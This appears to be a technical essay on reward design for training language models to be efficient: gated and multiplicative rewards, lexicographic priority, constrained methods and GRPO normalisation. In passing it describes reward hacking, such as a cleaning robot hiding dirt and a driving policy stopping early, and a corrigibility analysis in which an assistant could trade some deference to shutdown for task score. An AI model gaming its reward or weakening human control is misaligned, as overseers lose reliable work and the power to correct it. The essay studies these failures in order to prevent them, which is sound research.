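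### Why failure has to score zero

Multiplying the efficiency term by c removes it when the task fails, because c is then 0. Designers sometimes score success as +1 and failure as −1 instead, in which case multiplying by c reverses the sign of the efficiency term on failures.

Suppose the reward is the task score, 1 for success and −1 for failure, multiplied by an efficiency factor that runs from 0.5 for the most wasteful attempts to 1 for the most efficient. The most efficient success gets 1 and the most wasteful gets 0.5, as intended. But the most efficient failure gets −1 and the most wasteful gets −0.5, so a failing model can halve its penalty by using as many tokens as possible. This reward would teach the model to ramble on hard questions, whereas the additive reward taught it to give up on them quickly.

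The bonus form c·(1 + w·e) has the same fault if c is −1 for a failure. With w = 0.5, answer C would earn −1.15 and answer D −1.48, so the longer wrong answer would again earn the higher reward.

One easy repair is to shift the scale so that failure scores 0 before multiplying. Another is to leave the task score alone and gate only the bonus, as in r + w·c·e, where r is +1 or −1 and c is still 1 or 0. Every failure then earns −1, and successes earn between 1 and 1 + w. Failure can have any constant score, as long as the efficiency factor does not multiply it.

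Negative scores are common enough for this to matter. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* scores a response that exceeds the length limit as −1, below an ordinary wrong answer at 0. Multiplying that −1 by a length discount would reduce the penalty for the responses it was meant to deter. Neural scorers, which developers use where no answer key exists, can also give negative numbers. In experiments with such a scorer, Li, Lou and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response and pass the difference through a sigmoid, so that every reward lies between 0 and 1. They give training stability as the reason, but they would need some such step anyway, because multiplying by a length discount would raise a score of −2.

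However, the sigmoid never reaches 0, so a poor response still gets a small positive score, and the efficiency factor applies to it too.

### When success is a matter of degree

Many tasks have degrees of success. A program may pass seven of its eight tests, and essays vary in quality. If c is a graded score from 0 to 1, the conditional bonus and the product are no longer the same reward, and a designer has to choose between them.

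Li, Lou and colleagues argue that gates which open only for a perfect score do not carry over to graded rewards. They propose multiplication as a continuous version of the gate, and they say that it removes the compensatory effect of addition. This is true when the task score is 0. For any other score, a product lets efficiency make up for quality, as we can see by taking logarithms:

log(c·e) = log c + log e.

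Multiplying quality c by efficiency e still lets efficiency make up for lower quality, because ranking responses by c·e is the same as ranking them by the additive reward log c + log e. A response with c = 0.9 and e = 0.5 earns 0.45, while one with a third less quality but twice the efficiency (c = 0.6, e = 1) earns 0.60. The product prevents this trade-off only when c = 0, where log c is minus infinity. The minimum has the same weakness, since min(0.9, 0.5) is 0.5 and min(0.6, 1) is 0.6.

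The reward that Li, Lou and colleagues use, which they call GR³, is milder than c·e. It is

task score / (1 + α·length / average length),

where the average is over the group of responses to the same question, and their chosen α is 0.33. A response of average length has its task score divided by 1.33, and a response of half that length has it divided by 1.165. The ratio of the two divisors is 0.876, so halving the length makes up for a task score about 12% lower. An answer with a score of 0.85 and average length earns 0.639, and an answer with a score of 0.75 and half the length earns 0.644. The worse answer wins, though only just.

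Brevity cannot make up for a task score more than 25% below that of an average-length response, because the task score is divided by 1.33 at average length and by 1 at almost no length. The plain product c·e has no such limit. For example, a response with c = 0.1 and e = 1 gets a higher reward than one with c = 0.9 and e = 0.1.

Multiplying reward terms can also reward the wrong behavior outside language models. The public leaderboard for CARLA, a driving simulator, has scored drives by multiplying the fraction of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. Suppose each infraction carries a factor of 0.7. A car that finishes the route with two infractions scores 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while a car that drives 60% of the route without a fault and then stops in the road scores 0.60. So a driving policy that has driven 60% of the route cleanly and is likely to commit two infractions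 on the rest scores higher by stopping. The product rewards stopping early because the score is positive well before the car arrives.

Could a smaller weight keep quality first? Take c·(1 + w·e) with graded c. For a better response to win whatever its efficiency, the worse one must lose even with e = 1, which means

c_low·(1 + w) < c_high, or w < c_high / c_low − 1.

The top two score levels set the tightest limit on w. With five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), w must stay below 1/0.75 − 1, or one third. With steps of 0.01, w must stay below about 0.01, so efficiency hardly affects the reward. If the score can take any value between 0 and 1, no positive w is small enough.

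No reward formula can always put quality ahead of efficiency when the quality score c is continuous. Each value of c would need its own interval of rewards, running from the reward at e = 0 up to the reward at e = 1, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But a single list can hold every fraction, while no list can hold every number between 0 and 1, so there are more values of c than possible intervals.

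Probably no one would want strict priority for quality with a continuous score anyway. A response that a judge scores at 0.901 after 10,000 tokens would have to beat one that scores 0.900 after 100, and the judge's scores are surely not that precise. A developer therefore has to accept some trade-off between quality and length, and the one in GR³, 12% for half the length, may be sensible. But efficiency is then no longer a tie-breaker, and calling the reward a gate hides the trade-off.

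A developer who does want priority can use a coarse scale. *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) trains a search agent whose answers a language model grades on the five levels above. The reward for an answer is 0.9·c, and a bonus raises it by 0.5% for each tool call, up to a maximum of 15%. This bonus encourages effort rather than efficiency, but the arithmetic of the gate is the same. A fully correct answer earns one third more than a mostly correct one before any bonus, which is well above the 15% cap. A mostly correct answer with the full bonus therefore earns 0.675 × 1.15 = 0.776, while a fully correct answer with no bonus earns 0.9.

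Nong and colleagues apply their format and repetition penalties outside the gate, which can put a fully correct answer below a mostly correct one. A fully correct answer that used no tools and left its reasoning block unclosed loses 0.2 and earns 0.70, less than the mostly correct answer with its full bonus. They may consider that acceptable, since malformed output can break the software that reads it, but anyone who checks only the gated part of such a reward will miss the reversal.

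Another solution is to give graded credit for the task but open the gate only for complete success. Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian (2026), in *ISA-Bench*, do this in a benchmark of programming puzzles with unfamiliar instruction sets. For most of the puzzles the reward is

0.7 × (share of tests passed) + 0.3 × efficiency,

where the second term applies only if the program passes every test. In the puzzles about circuits, efficiency is the number of logic gates in a reference solution divided by the number in the model's solution, up to a maximum of 1. One model's circuit passed 5 of 8 tests and earned 0.44. A circuit that passed 7 would earn 0.61 however few gates it had, and a hopelessly wasteful one that passed all 8 would earn just over 0.70.

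This rule keeps the order however fine the scale is, because efficiency earns nothing until the task is complete. The weight of 0.3 can stay the same for 8 tests or 800. But the margin shrinks from 0.0875 with 8 tests to less than 0.001 with 800, because passing all but one test earns almost as much as passing them all. The rule also needs a point at which the task counts as complete, such as passing every test in a suite, and an essay has no such point. Pola and colleagues published the reward with their benchmark but did not train a model on it.

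*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a reward that looks similar but has its switch the wrong way round. The system trains a model to write research proposals, and a judge checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary: grounding, feasibility, a clear problem, risks and method. The other four are layout, writing, innovation and length. The paper calls its reward lexicographic, with primary objectives to be satisfied before secondary ones count. The printed formula is as follows:

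- If the proposal meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it meets.
- Otherwise, the reward is the number of items it meets out of all nine.

A proposal that meets all five primary items therefore earns 5, while one that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7. If a revision of the second proposal also meets a fourth primary item, its reward drops from 7 to 4. The paper's rationale is that secondary items should not dilute the signal once the primary ones are nearly complete. The formula works as intended within each branch, but crossing from one branch to the other can lower the reward by up to three points.

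The trained model's proposals seem to be close to that boundary. In the paper's evaluation, which used a different judge than training did, proposals that the model had revised after feedback met an average of 3.2 primary items and about 2.6 secondary ones. A proposal with three primary items and 2.6 secondary ones would earn 5.6 points, and meeting a fourth primary item would lower its reward by 1.6. If the training code follows the printed formula, the reward favored stopping at three primary items.

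A simple fix is to award five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item, in every case. Three primary items and all four secondary ones then earn 19 points, while four primary items alone earn 20, so no number of secondary items can make up for a missing primary one.

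## Priority in one attempt and priority on average

Under a gated reward, efficiency only breaks ties between two finished attempts, because every success outscores every failure and failures earn nothing for efficiency. But training compares policies by their average reward, and efficiency gains can raise that average even while the success rate falls.

A policy with success rate p earns 1 + w·e on the attempts that succeed and nothing on the rest. Its average gated reward is therefore

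p·(1 + w·e),

where e is now the average efficiency of the successful attempts. Suppose a careful policy always succeeds but uses its whole budget, so p = 1.00 and e = 0. A hasty policy fails one attempt in ten and uses almost nothing, so p = 0.90 and e = 1. At w = 0.5, the careful policy averages 1.00 and the hasty one averages 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.35. Over 100 attempts, the hasty policy loses 10 points through its failures and gains 45 through the bonuses on its 90 successes.

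### How small the weight has to be

Take a careful policy with success rate p₁ and no efficiency, and a hasty one with success rate p₂ and full efficiency. The careful policy earns more if

p₂·(1 + w) < p₁, which means w < p₁/p₂ − 1.

Under the additive reward the condition is w < p₁ − p₂. The table compares the two limits:

| Success rate, careful | Success rate, hasty | Limit on w, additive reward | Limit on w, gated reward |
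|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The gate helps most on hard questions, where the additive reward is at its worst. On questions that the model nearly always gets right, the two rewards have almost the same limit, because the gate has hardly any failures to act on.

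With any positive weight w, a policy that succeeds less often can still earn a higher average reward by being more efficient. A fully efficient policy beats a fully wasteful one when its success rate is more than 1/(1 + w) times the other's. At w = 0.01, that threshold is just over 99% of the wasteful policy's success rate.

These worst cases assume that the two policies differ by the whole range of efficiency, which real policies rarely do. If the careful policy has e = 0.4 and the hasty one e = 0.6, then with the 10-point gap the careful policy still earns more reward on average at any weight up to 0.71.

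The damage also has a limit. Let p* be the highest success rate of any available policy. That policy earns at least p*, while a policy with success rate p earns at most p·(1 + w). So the policy with the highest gated reward must have a success rate of at least p*/(1 + w). It therefore loses at most a third of the attainable successes at w = 0.5, and just under 5% at w = 0.05. The additive reward guarantees a success rate of only p* − w, so it guarantees nothing on a question where p* is below w.

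Scoring efficiency relative to other attempts does not remove the incentive to be hasty. In *SCOPE*, the bonuses for successful attempts always average half the weight w, so a policy's average reward is p·(1 + w/2) if a success is worth 1. That is highest for the policy that succeeds most often. But each attempt's bonus still depends on how it compares with the others in its group. Suppose w = 0.5, careful attempts always succeed, and hasty ones succeed 90% of the time. If every attempt in a large group is careful, each gets 1.25. A single hasty attempt in that group would win nearly every comparison if it succeeded, and would average 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.35. If every attempt is hasty, they average 1.125, and a single careful attempt would get only 1.00. A hasty attempt averages more than a careful one at every mixture of the two, even though going from all careful to all hasty lowers the average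 reward from 1.25 to 1.125.

### The best policy and the whole ranking

One might claim that a small weight on efficiency makes the right policy score highest. A stronger claim is that it ranks all policies lexicographically, by success rate first and by efficiency only between policies with equal success rates.

Here are three invented policies:

| Policy | Success rate | Efficiency of successes | Average gated reward at w = 0.1 |
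|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.969 |
| Brisk | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.007 |
| Hasty | 0.90 | 1 | 0.990 |

The brisk policy is lexicographically best, and it has the highest gated reward for any positive weight below about 0.15. The modest claim holds for any finite list of policies. Let δ be the gap between the highest success rate on the list and the next highest. The average bonus is at most w, so when w is below δ, the bonus cannot make up for a drop of δ in the success rate. A random mixture of the listed policies earns a weighted average of their rewards, so it cannot earn more than the best of them.

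The ambitious claim is false. At w = 0.1, the hasty policy ranks above the thorough one. A weight below 0.07 corrects that, but other policies are still ranked wrongly. For example, a policy that is brisk 99% of the time and hasty 1% of the time has a success rate of 0.9495, so it should rank below the thorough policy. At w = 0.05, however, it earns 0.978 and the thorough policy earns 0.960. For any positive w, a mixture with a small enough share of haste ranks above the thorough policy despite succeeding less often.

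Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that the ranking of policies below the best one matters. If the task is just one desired policy that never randomises, a reward can always express it, for example by giving 0 for the desired action in each state and −1 for any other action. But training in a complex environment rarely reaches the best policy, so a useful reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

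This point applies especially to language models. In principle, a model could memorise the shortest right answer to every training question, and any positive weight would make this policy the best one. In practice, a model has to use the same parameters for all questions and answer them with methods that sometimes fail. The trade-off between success and efficiency arises among the policies it can reach.

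### Why no reward can express the order

A policy's success rate can take any value between 0 and 1, even if each attempt only passes or fails. The counting argument that rules out strict priority for a continuous quality score therefore also applies to success rates. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic statement of this result in 1954. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain it geometrically. No mapping from a lexicographically ordered square to a line preserves the order, even though the square and the line contain equally many points.

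The underlying reason is continuity, one of the four axioms of expected utility theory. If someone prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z, continuity requires that some gamble between X and Z be exactly as good as getting Y for certain. Let X be a success at no cost, Y a success that uses the whole budget, and Z a failure. Under the gated reward, X is worth 1 + w, Y is worth 1, and Z is worth 0. A gamble that gives X with probability α and Z otherwise is therefore as good as Y when α = 1/(1 + w), or two thirds when w = 0.5, so the weight w determines how much risk of failure the savings can justify.

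Lexicographic order has no such exchange rate, because no value of α makes the gamble exactly as good as Y. The gamble is worse than Y whenever α is below 1, since it then has some chance of failure. At α = 1 the gamble is X, which is better than Y.

Shakerinava and colleagues build on a result that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy the other axioms but not continuity, a single number cannot represent them, but a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order can. One of their practical examples is an agent whose first priority is to reach a goal and whose second is to take as little time as possible. The developer here has the same problem and needs two numbers to represent these priorities.

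Skalse and Abate prove a broader result about Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. If any such reward produces the ranking of all policies that some combination of objectives requires, then a fixed weighted sum of those objectives produces it too, so a more complex Markovian formula can't achieve any additional rankings. The gated reward is a weighted sum of c and c·e, since c·(1 + w·e) = c + w·(c·e).

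Their proof for lexicographic order is short. Suppose that a reward R ranked all policies lexicographically. It would never rank a policy with a lower success rate above one with a higher rate, so changing the policy could never raise R while lowering the average of c. Since neither R nor c is constant, the result of Skalse, Howe and colleagues on hackable pairs implies that R and c rank all policies identically. But R must rank the brisk policy above the thorough one, and c ranks them equally, so R cannot exist. A similar result rules out a reward for the rule "be as efficient as possible, provided that the success rate is at least 95%", except in degenerate cases where every policy or no policy meets the condition.

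### Enforcing the order outside the reward

A developer who wants real priority can leave the two objectives separate and let the training procedure enforce the order. The oldest of these methods is thresholded lexicographic learning, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed in 1998. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works:

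1. For each objective, the agent learns a value for every action in every state, meaning the total reward it expects if it takes that action and then continues well.
2. The developer sets a threshold for the primary objective. Any value above the threshold counts as equal to it.
3. In each state, the agent keeps only the actions whose primary value reaches the threshold.
4. Among these, it picks the one with the highest secondary value. If no action reaches the threshold, it goes by the primary objective alone.

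With a threshold of 0.95, an agent choosing among three actions with success rates of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90 would rule out the last and take the more efficient of the other two.

The method is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Ordinary value learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value in terms of the best value available in the next state. The equation fails with thresholds because whether the next action is good enough can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. Vamplew and colleagues had earlier shown that the method can fail when the primary objective gives rewards along the way instead of only at the end.

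Tercan and Prabhu found a further failure in a maze. The agent's primary objective is to reach a goal square, which gives the only reward, and its secondary objective is to avoid penalty squares. With discounting, only the final move onto the goal has full value, so every earlier move falls below the threshold and the agent ignores the penalties. Without discounting, every move has full value because the agent could always go to the goal later, so it never has to reach it. A secondary objective that penalises each step, as an efficiency score does, gives the agent a reason to finish. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that earlier tests missed the problem because they used secondary objectives of this kind.

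Their alternative updates the policy directly. It improves the primary objective until that objective reaches its threshold, then improves the secondary one, adjusting the direction of each update to avoid harming the primary one. In two maze experiments, 7 of 10 training runs in the first and 4 of 10 in the second produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. This is unreliable, but better than a method that cannot solve the mazes at all.

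*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed threshold with a tolerance. Its value-based agent keeps only the actions whose primary value is within the tolerance of the highest, then filters those the same way by secondary value. When it estimates the secondary value of a later state, it considers only the actions it would keep there.

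They prove that this converges to the lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two action values. The last condition has the same problem as the weight did with δ, because nobody knows the smallest difference in advance. With a larger tolerance, the loss on the primary objective can reach the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A tolerance of 0.001 with γ = 0.99 allows a loss of 0.1, since small losses add up over many steps. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the bound is infinite and so doesn't limit the loss.

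Their other method suits language models better because it adjusts a policy's parameters and needs no table of action values. It first trains the policy on the primary objective and records the level reached. It then trains on the secondary objective plus λ times the primary one. The multiplier λ rises while the primary objective is below the recorded level minus a small tolerance, and falls while it is above that threshold, though never below zero. Both stages can run at once if the policy learns the secondary objective much more slowly than the primary one.

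Constrained optimisation uses the same device but starts from a level that the developer chooses. Suppose the developer wants the most efficient successes subject to a success rate of at least 0.95. Training then maximises

(average of c·e) + λ·(p − 0.95),

and adjusts λ as it goes. Dividing by λ gives p plus 1/λ times the average of c·e, apart from a constant. That is the average gated reward with w = 1/λ, so the method amounts to a gated reward whose weight adjusts itself.

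If the only options are the careful policy (p = 1.00, e = 0) and the hasty one (p = 0.90, e = 1), the best way to meet the 0.95 requirement is to use each half the time. Adjusting the weight can achieve this even mixture, but no fixed weight singles it out. At w = 1/9, both policies earn exactly 1.00, and so does every mixture of them. The careful policy earns the most at any smaller weight, and the hasty policy does at any larger one.

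A constraint with a fixed multiplier is an ordinary penalty. Osei repaired the cleaning robot with such a penalty, subtracting 2 points each time it hid dirt or finished an episode still holding some. The robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four units of dirt, but it also needed demonstrations of proper cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. Every increase in the sensor's count must come from either a delivery or a penalised act, so a hard cap of K penalised acts per episode would guarantee that deliveries fall short of the increase by at most K. The fixed penalty gives no such guarantee, and Osei did not train a robot with the cap.

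Constrained and lexicographic problems are closely related. Tercan and Prabhu note that one can solve a lexicographic problem with thresholds as a series of constrained problems, adding objectives in order of importance until no policy can satisfy them all. According to *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017), Pineda and colleagues had shown how to turn a constrained problem into a series of lexicographic problems with slack.

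Slack, which Wray and colleagues introduced in 2015, is how far the primary objective may fall below its best attainable value. With a slack of 2 points, for example, the success rate must be within 2 points of the best attainable rate, rather than above a fixed threshold such as 95%. This is useful when nobody knows what success rate is realistic. Tercan and Prabhu explain that the method is guaranteed to reach the desired policy only if the slack is below a certain limit, which is usually too small to be of much use. Other researchers have ignored the limit and still found the method helpful.

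All these methods need something that a gated reward doesn't:

| Method | What the developer sets | What training has to keep track of |
|---|---|---|
| Gated reward | A weight | One reward per attempt |
| Thresholded learning | A required level of success | Separate action values for each objective |
| Slack | A permitted loss of success | Separate action values and the best attainable success |
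| Lexicographic policy training | The order and a small tolerance | The level of success reached, a multiplier and several learning speeds |
| Constraint with a learned multiplier | A required level of success | The current success rate and a multiplier |

Tracking the success rate on a single question precisely takes many responses. With 16 responses and a true success rate of 0.95, the measured rate has a standard error of about 5 points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 475 responses. A developer can pool many questions instead, but then the requirement applies to the average success rate across them, and training could meet it even if the success rate on hard questions falls.

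### Does strict priority leave efficiency any say?

Under strict priority, efficiency almost never affects which of two policies ranks higher, because their success rates are almost never exactly the same. If 10,000 more tokens of checking raise the success rate from 0.9500 to 0.9501, lexicographic order requires the model to use them. Shakerinava and colleagues state that an infinitesimal gain on the first objective outranks a large gain on the second.

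Skalse and colleagues found a version of this problem when they tested agents in a grid where the first priority was to avoid unsafe squares and the second was to reach a goal quickly. A random push sometimes moved the agent off course, so almost any route carried some risk. The safest agent never earned any reward for the goal. Two of their other lexicographic agents earned the highest reward and were about as safe as most of the constrained methods, so the outcome depends on the algorithm as well as the order of priorities.

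The opposite problem arises when no policy can improve the primary objective. In a simulated road junction, none of the methods reduced collisions much below the level of a random driver, and the lexicographic agents turned to the secondary objective of reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but the same behavior could be harmful in a language model. On a question that the model never solves, every policy ties at p = 0, and if the secondary objective is e, the policy that guesses fastest is preferred. Even under a strict priority order, the secondary objective should therefore be c·e, which is zero for every failed attempt.

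The standard reply to the first problem is that thresholds and slack give efficiency its say back. Once 95% counts as good enough, the model can spend its remaining effort on being brief. This works, but the developer then has to define slack carefully. Suppose we treat any two policies within 2 points of each other as equal and let efficiency decide between them:

| Policy | Success rate | Efficiency |
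|---|---|---|
| P | 0.950 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.935 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.920 | 1 |

Q beats P because they are within 2 points and Q is more efficient. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because they are 3 points apart and P succeeds more often. The comparisons are circular, so no policy is best. Measuring slack from the highest success rate avoids this. Only P and Q are within 2 points of 0.950, and Q is chosen because it is more efficient than P.

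With slack, the order is also no longer strict, because the developer accepts some lost successes in return for efficiency. A gated reward with a small weight w makes the same trade. Its best policy keeps at least 1/(1 + w) of the attainable successes, so a developer who would accept a 2% relative loss can set w to about 0.02. Under slack, the model may lose the full allowed share of successes for a trivial gain in efficiency, whereas the best policy under the gated reward gives up successes only if the efficiency gained adds at least as much reward as the lost successes remove. The gated reward's trade-off is probably closer to what most developers want.

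### A safety proposal that relies on weight gaps

Strict priority is appealing in AI safety because designers want some requirements to outrank the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) applies it to corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. An assistant receives five separate scores: deference to humans, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and usefulness at the task. Nayebi describes the way these scores are combined as lexicographic.

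As with *EvoIdeator*, the formula differs from the label. The assistant maximises a weighted sum,

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with weights that decrease from deference to the task and are far enough apart for safety to dominate. This is an additive reward. Nayebi criticises methods that merge all norms into one learned number, and the sum is also one number, although its parts stay separate and the designer fixes the weights.

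It can nevertheless work, because the scores have gaps. In the basic version, a one-round game, the assistant can disable the off switch and act, wait for a human decision, or shut itself down. Waiting scores +1 on deference and acting scores −1, so acting costs 2α₁. At most, acting could gain 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on impact and 2Bα₅ on the task, where B is the largest size of the task score. Waiting is therefore better if

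2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅,

which is Nayebi's first condition, doubled. (The weight α₂ is missing because, under the paper's definitions, the off switch counts as working in every state, which makes that score always zero.)

Impact is a matter of degree, so its condition, α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)·α₅, needs the extra assumption that |c_min| is the smallest impact penalty any harmful action can incur. With B = 1 and a smallest penalty of 0.1, low impact must weigh more than 20 times as much as the task. If the smallest penalty is 0.001, the ratio must exceed 2,000. If penalties can be arbitrarily small, no ratio is large enough, just as no positive w protects every gap in success rate.

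Nayebi proves that the best policy in the one-round game always waits, tells the truth and has no avoidable impact. If the scores are learned and the planning is imperfect, another theorem limits the probability of a violation to a constant times the total error. The constant depends on the weights. For example, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all the conditions when B = 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.1. The constant is then about 11, so an error of 0.01 would allow a violation up to 11% of the time. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to tasks with many steps, again as a limit on the probability of violations.

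The proof for deference relies on the assistant being able to choose to wait, but a model cannot simply choose to succeed at a maths problem. If deference were also uncertain, the weighted sum would start to trade some of it for a higher task score. Suppose that, with the same weights, a plan lowered the chance of deferring from 100% to 99% and raised the task score from −1 to +1. The plan would lose 0.68 points on deference and gain 2 on the task, so the assistant would prefer it.

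## What group-normalised training does to a gated reward

A gated reward can rank finished attempts as its designer wants and still train a model badly. Before GRPO uses a reward to update the model, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, and both steps can change the effect of the efficiency bonus.

### The weight cancels when every answer is right

Suppose all four responses to an easy question are correct, with efficiencies of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Under c·(1 + w·e), their mean reward is 1 + w/2 and the standard deviation is about 0.373w:

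| e | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −w/2 | −1.34 |
| 1/3 | 1 + w/3 | −w/6 | −0.45 |
| 2/3 | 1 + 2w/3 | w/6 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 + w | w/2 | 1.34 |

The differences and the standard deviation are both proportional to w, so the advantages are the same at w = 0.5 and at w = 0.0001. Efficiency was supposed to break ties, but making w small does not weaken its effect when it does. The least efficient response gets −1.34 although it is correct, a larger penalty than the −1 that a wrong answer gets in a half-correct group when c is the only reward.

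The additive reward has the same problem in groups where every response fails. The gate fixes it there by setting all the rewards to 0, but doesn't fix it in groups where every response succeeds, which become common as a model improves. With 16 responses per question, every response is correct in 19% of groups at a success rate of 0.90, 44% at 0.95 and 85% at 0.99.

The division also removes the size of the savings from the advantages. Four correct responses of 300, 301, 302 and 303 tokens get the same advantages as four of 300, 500, 700 and 900. The pressure to be brief therefore doesn't weaken as answers get shorter, and an all-correct group doesn't show when the model is about to become too brief to be reliable.

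An experiment by Li, Lou and colleagues seems to show this happening. They trained a small model with Arora and Zanette's length discount at two strengths, α = 0.01 and α = 0.2, and compared it with GRPO trained on correctness alone and with their own GR³. All results are from step 800. MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems that are fairly easy for these models, while AIME is much harder.

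| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 87.2% | 5,788 | 41.0% | 12,885 |
| Discount, α = 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,349 | 41.4% | 9,544 |
| Discount, α = 0.2 | 60.5% | 1,265 | 41.3% | 10,412 |
| GR³ | 88.7% | 2,405 | 44.0% | 8,760 |

Making the discount twenty times weaker hardly changed the length of the MATH-500 responses. Accuracy fell less, but it still fell by 11 points, a large loss for a discount that can never take more than 1% off a reward. In one example, the question was what 7 + 2i becomes after a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin. The trained model wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

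Li, Lou and colleagues blame the discount formula, which divides differences in length by their standard deviation before applying the sigmoid. On easy questions the lengths are similar, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. This explains why small differences in length matter, but not how a 1% discount could shorten responses by three quarters. Dividing the rewards by their own standard deviation can explain the size of that effect.

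If so, the problem comes from combining this reward with this training method. Li, Lou and colleagues report using GRPO's standard advantages throughout. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Arora and Zanette's method as subtracting the mean of the other responses' rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, so a 1% discount stays at 1%.

### Right answers with negative advantages

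Separately, subtracting the mean can lead training to make a right answer less likely, if the answer is long enough for the length term to pull its reward below the group's average.

Li, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six responses, three right and three wrong. The right ones are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long, and after a length discount their rewards are 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.255 and the standard deviation is 0.301, so the advantages are 1.58, 1.15 and −0.18 for the right answers and −0.85 for each wrong one. Without the discount, each right answer would have an advantage of 1.

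(The paper says that the third advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, which mixes two definitions of the standard deviation. Dividing the summed squares by six gives a fall from 1 to −0.18, and dividing by five gives a fall from 0.91 to −0.17. The sign changes either way.)

The example depends on an extreme discount, though. Arora and Zanette's formula produces those rewards only at α = 1, which is outside the range they allow. At α = 0.2, the 4,000-token answer would get a reward of 0.84 and have an advantage of +0.86. In this group, the advantage becomes negative only when α exceeds about 0.9.

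The problem arises at much lower strengths when most of the group is right, because the mean is then close to the reward for a success. Under c·(1 + w·e), a success with no efficiency earns 1. If a share p of the group is right, with an average efficiency of ē, the group's mean is p·(1 + w·ē), and the inefficient success falls below it when

w > (1 − p) / (p·ē).

Here are the limits for a group of 16 with ē = 0.5:

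| Right answers in the group | Largest w that never discourages a right answer |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0 |

Li, Lou and colleagues argue that when nearly all responses are right, the longer ones must get negative advantages, however small the length penalty. Strictly, this holds only when all are right. If one answer in 16 is wrong, the penalty's weight can be as high as 0.13 without giving the longer correct responses negative advantages.

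Li, Chen and colleagues also applied six published rewards to a group of ten answers, eight of them right. All six rewards gave at least one right answer a negative advantage. Arora and Zanette's discount, at α = 0.4, did this only to the longest right answer, which got −0.02. L1's clipped product gave that answer −1.48, the same as the wrong ones. HAPO, which compares each response with the shortest correct one found so far, gave six of the eight right answers negative advantages.

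Li, Chen and colleagues call this the root cause of the accuracy that models lose in efficiency training. It may be part of the cause, but a negative sign isn't an error in itself. Without the division, subtracting the group's mean doesn't change the average direction of the update over many groups. In the six-response example, training pushes the wrong answers down more than four times as hard as the long right one. It pushes the long right one down because shorter right answers exist, which is what an efficiency reward is meant to do. The more serious worry is that a long solution may contain checks and second attempts that the model needs on other, harder problems, and the update makes all of those tokens less likely.

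### Collapse

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* followed such rewards over long training runs. The experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 maths problems, with 16 responses per question. They kept all other settings the same and varied the reward:

c·(1 + 0.3·e) − (1 − c)·β·e,

where e = 1 − (reasoning tokens / 8,192) and β sets the length penalty on wrong answers. Every response could also earn a point for correct formatting. With β = 0 this is a gated reward, and they ran it twice from different random starts. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, where the untrained model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens:

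| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

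Every run with a length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even at β = 0.01. One of the two gated runs also collapsed. The paper concludes that penalising the length of wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable, and that gating the length term is necessary but not sufficient to prevent it.

These five runs are weak evidence for the first half of that conclusion. Four of them collapsed. Two of the five were gated, so even if β made no difference, there was a 40% chance that the one that didn't collapse would be gated. The timing also fits poorly, since the run with the largest β was the last of the four to collapse.

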